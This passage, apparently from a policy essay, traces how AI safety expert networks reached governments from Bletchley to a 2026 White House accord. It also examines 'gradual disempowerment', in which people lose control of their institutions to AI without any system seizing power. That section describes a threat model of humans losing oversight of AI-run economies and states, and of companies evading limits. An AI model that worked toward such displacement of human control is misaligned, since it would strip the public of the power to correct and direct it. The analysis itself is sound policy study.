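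The same names recur among the drafters of the main documents, as Haas would expect in an epistemic community. Bengio sat on the Singapore steering committee, co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, and co-wrote a widely signed memo on the future of AI summits. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 29 national governments. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing also sat on the steering committee and co-wrote the memo, and he is a leading member of China's AI safety body. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, worked on the Singapore document, the memo and Saeri's survey. This overlap is good evidence of a real network that crosses political borders, but it also means that several statements of consensus are less independent than they look.

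### From Bletchley to the White House accord

These experts gained access to governments quickly. The main events also show how different kinds of access can be.

| Date | Event | What the experts gained |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain holds the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park | a hearing from heads of government |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | government posts |
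| May 2024 | AI companies promise at the Seoul summit to set out how they will manage severe risks | voluntary promises |
| November 2024 | The institutes' international network first meets, in San Francisco | regular contact between those posts |
| February 2025 | Chinese institutions launch a counterpart body | a Chinese channel |
| June 2026 | President Trump signs an order on early access to advanced models | a minor, advisory role |
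| September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | more voluntary promises |

Governments have heard the experts' advice. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit the first two summits with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI and with prompting companies to take safety more seriously. These writers are not neutral judges, since they include Bengio, Xue and other people who advise governments on AI. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes much of the experts' success to practical tools, especially evaluations that give officials a number. That is plausible, because an official deciding whether a model is dangerous can use a test result more easily than a philosophical argument.

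The experts' posts have survived changes of government, though with a narrower mission. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. That June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on innovation and national security. Both institutes kept testing models. CAISI had inherited agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

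This supports Haas's idea that institutions outlast the politicians who create them, but it fits at least as well with the condition in Cross's table that experts do best when their aims suit existing institutions. Security officials found it useful to test whether AI could help people with weapons or hacking, so the experts could keep doing those tests. Work on AI's effects on society in general had no similar group to protect it.

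Holding a post did not put the experts in charge. Trump's June 2026 order invites companies to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and a cybersecurity agency lead the process, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues write that nobody knows whether CAISI's tests will be part of this process or run alongside it. French marine scientists had been in a similar position.

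China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has even less authority at home. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it through dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The association is a network of universities and research institutes centred on Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. It mainly represents China in talks abroad and does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

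The founders had picked up many of their ideas from foreign colleagues, much as Soviet scientists had from American strategists. They had also long warned about catastrophic risks, so their concern was probably sincere. Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted a say in international discussions, while its priority at home remained economic growth. A speech by President Xi Jinping suggested that the group might be influencing his thinking, but the speech is weak evidence without a change in policy.

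The experts have changed fewer binding rules. Trump's order expressly rules out compulsory licences or approval before release, and the accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later announcements list under SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, internal and outside audits, and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

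In early December the companies and the president's AI task force set deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company breaks its promise, but missing one is not against the law.

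The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. At the signing, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. That suggests companies signed partly because of public opinion, not solely because of experts' influence.

There are some exceptions. California now requires AI developers to report on four categories of risk that draw on expert reports. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants said that Chinese AI law also includes risk categories from international scientific reviews. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess risks, but the EU proposed it in 2021, before any of the summits. In 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months. The experts seem to have had more influence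 on which dangers governments list than on what companies must do about them.

### What the public worries about

Concern about AI is widespread. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed with the statement about extinction that the researchers had signed. In 2026, participants in Tanner's discussion described negative attitudes toward AI across Western publics. They said that job loss was a main worry and that many people felt AI was inevitable.

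Neither piece of evidence measures salience well. The poll is old, and agreeing with a sentence that a pollster reads out takes no effort. The other evidence comes from policy specialists giving their impressions. The usual poll question, which asks people to name the country's most important problem, would be more informative.

Votes on data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are stronger evidence because people had to turn out to cast them. In November 2026 voters in several American towns backed restrictions on the centres. Opponents mostly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

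AI is therefore no longer a low-salience issue, at least where someone wants to build a data centre. But these voters were responding to something they could see or would have to pay for. Politicians have also tended to respond to tangible problems. In June 2026, leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed on measures to protect children from unsuitable chatbots and AI-generated abuse material. Hardly anyone has voted on what happens when many AI systems interact, or on how much of a government's work AI should do.

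A structural risk can stay obscure even when the technology behind it is unpopular. Someone who dislikes AI may never have heard the argument that people could lose influence over their own institutions. Public concern may also push policy in another direction. For example, a town that blocks a data centre protects its water supply but does not affect who makes decisions at a bank or a ministry.

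### Gradual disempowerment as a test case

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control of their societies little by little, without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey him.

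If AI could do this work better or more cheaply, institutions would need people less. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. A long general strike would ruin it, so it has to take the strikers seriously. If AI companies later provide 80 percent of the revenue, the same strike could cost it at most a fifth of its income. People could still vote and protest, but they would have less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which have less need to listen to their citizens.

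They also explain why people might not stop it. A company that insists on human decisions could lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. Institutions that now restrain each other could also fail together. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder version, people stay fairly rich but lose control over where the economy is going. In the worst version, they can't compete with AI for land and energy and can no longer meet their basic needs.

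Experts disagree about this account of the cause. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has a related theory, in which separate harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until a shock causes collapse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) blames institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe a society moving towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He thinks they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the strikes, movements and political conflicts that could slow AI down.

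Kulveit and colleagues' partial answer is that AI would help states predict and suppress unrest, and that people without jobs have little leverage. This explains why resistance might fail late in the process, but it explains less well why people would not resist earlier, while companies and governments still need them.

There is no agreed indicator either. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, AI's share, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complicated new laws are. Governments already measure labour's share, but it can also fall because of globalisation or monopolies, and national income might grow quickly while people lost influence. Nobody knows what level would be dangerous, and they list that as a research question, along with how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. *AI Researchers Must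 Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also calls for a formal definition, and warns that people might not detect the loss until they had given up authority.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measurement by studying real conversations with AI. It looks for cases in which users end up with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. A rise in such cases would be a useful warning. But the theory is about trade unions and parliaments losing power, and a study of conversations can't show whether that is happening.

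Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" to remedy the problem. They discuss compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, faster forms of democracy and AI representatives that would argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and a country that adopted them alone would fall behind. Saeri and colleagues did not ask in their survey which measures would work, so its results can't supply a plan either.

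No single ministry is responsible for the problem. AI institutes mostly test one model at a time, but people could lose influence even if every model did exactly what its owner wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the work in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people can still meet their needs. That would involve ministries of labour, finance and justice as well as competition authorities. Italy's marine scientists had the same difficulty. The list of risks in Saeri's survey also divides the subject into loss of human agency, concentration of power, unemployment and the interaction of many AI systems.

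The risk that AI will help people make biological weapons is much easier for experts to raise with governments. They can measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker and propose specific remedies, such as removing dangerous material from training data or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Security agencies also already have a reason to listen.

### What experts could do quietly

Experts could still make progress on gradual disempowerment by dividing it into parts that existing offices can handle. Statistics agencies could measure how much of the economy AI accounts for. Competition authorities could watch for concentrated power, and finance ministries could work out how to tax AI revenue. Central banks already study how AI affects markets. None of these offices would have to accept that humanity might go extinct, so experts would not have to settle their largest disagreement first.

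The ozone treaty is somewhat encouraging because governments agreed on research and monitoring two years before they agreed on limits. A comparable first step would be to require companies and public agencies to report which important decisions they leave to AI. Such a rule could pass without much public interest because it would be dull, and companies might not fight it hard because complying would be cheap.

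Another argument for acting before voters care is that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, as the United Nations' scientific panel warned in 2026. A slow loss of influence might never produce an event that gets people's attention, like the ozone hole or a bank failure, so somebody would have to watch the trend for them. But the panel declined to recommend any policy because its chairs thought doing so would politicise its evidence. If other experts are equally cautious, governments could have excellent measurements without any proposals for how to respond.

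### Why voters might have to be involved

Measuring a loss of influence does not reverse it. Remedies that might, such as heavy taxes on AI revenue or limits on what companies may automate, would take money and power from some of the world's richest companies and could slow the growth that governments want. AI companies have no equivalent of the substitutes DuPont expected to sell, because replacing human work is a large part of what they hope to sell.

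These companies are also among the experts. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the Singapore document, and executives joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch. Some of this involvement is unavoidable because companies know things about their newest models that nobody else does. Participants in Tanner's discussion complained that outsiders could see little of how the companies manage risks internally. Bank supervisors depended on banks for information in much the same way. If AI policy continues to draw little public attention, Culpepper's theory predicts that the companies will usually get the rules they prefer.

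The companies' presence does not prove that they distorted the advice. The Singapore document calls for outside scrutiny and stronger accountability, which companies might have been expected to resist. But a company can more easily support research on dangerous models than a policy that would shrink its market. Saeri's panel judged the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. The companies with the most responsibility would therefore escape much of the harm, while any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

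The theory itself also supports mass politics. If people's bargaining power comes from the need for their work, they should use it while that need still exists. How much influence people ought to keep is also a question of values, on which AI experts have no special authority. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, institutions disempower people by treating public deliberation as inefficient. If so, experts who manage the problem without the public might make this disempowerment worse.

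A popular movement may already be forming. Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Jedlička expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. But a movement can win measures that are too broad or too easy to avoid. Whaling campaigners won a ban that also covered species in no danger of extinction, and a company that loses a vote on a data centre can look for another town.

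Expert networks therefore seem able to secure measurement and disclosure, but probably not anything that redistributes power. Public anger could make stronger measures possible, but only if someone has a workable proposal ready when people start paying attention, as Culpepper argues about scandals. Experts do not yet have one for gradual disempowerment. If anger about AI grows soon, it will probably lead to rules on electricity bills, layoffs and children's chatbots, for which politicians already have proposals.
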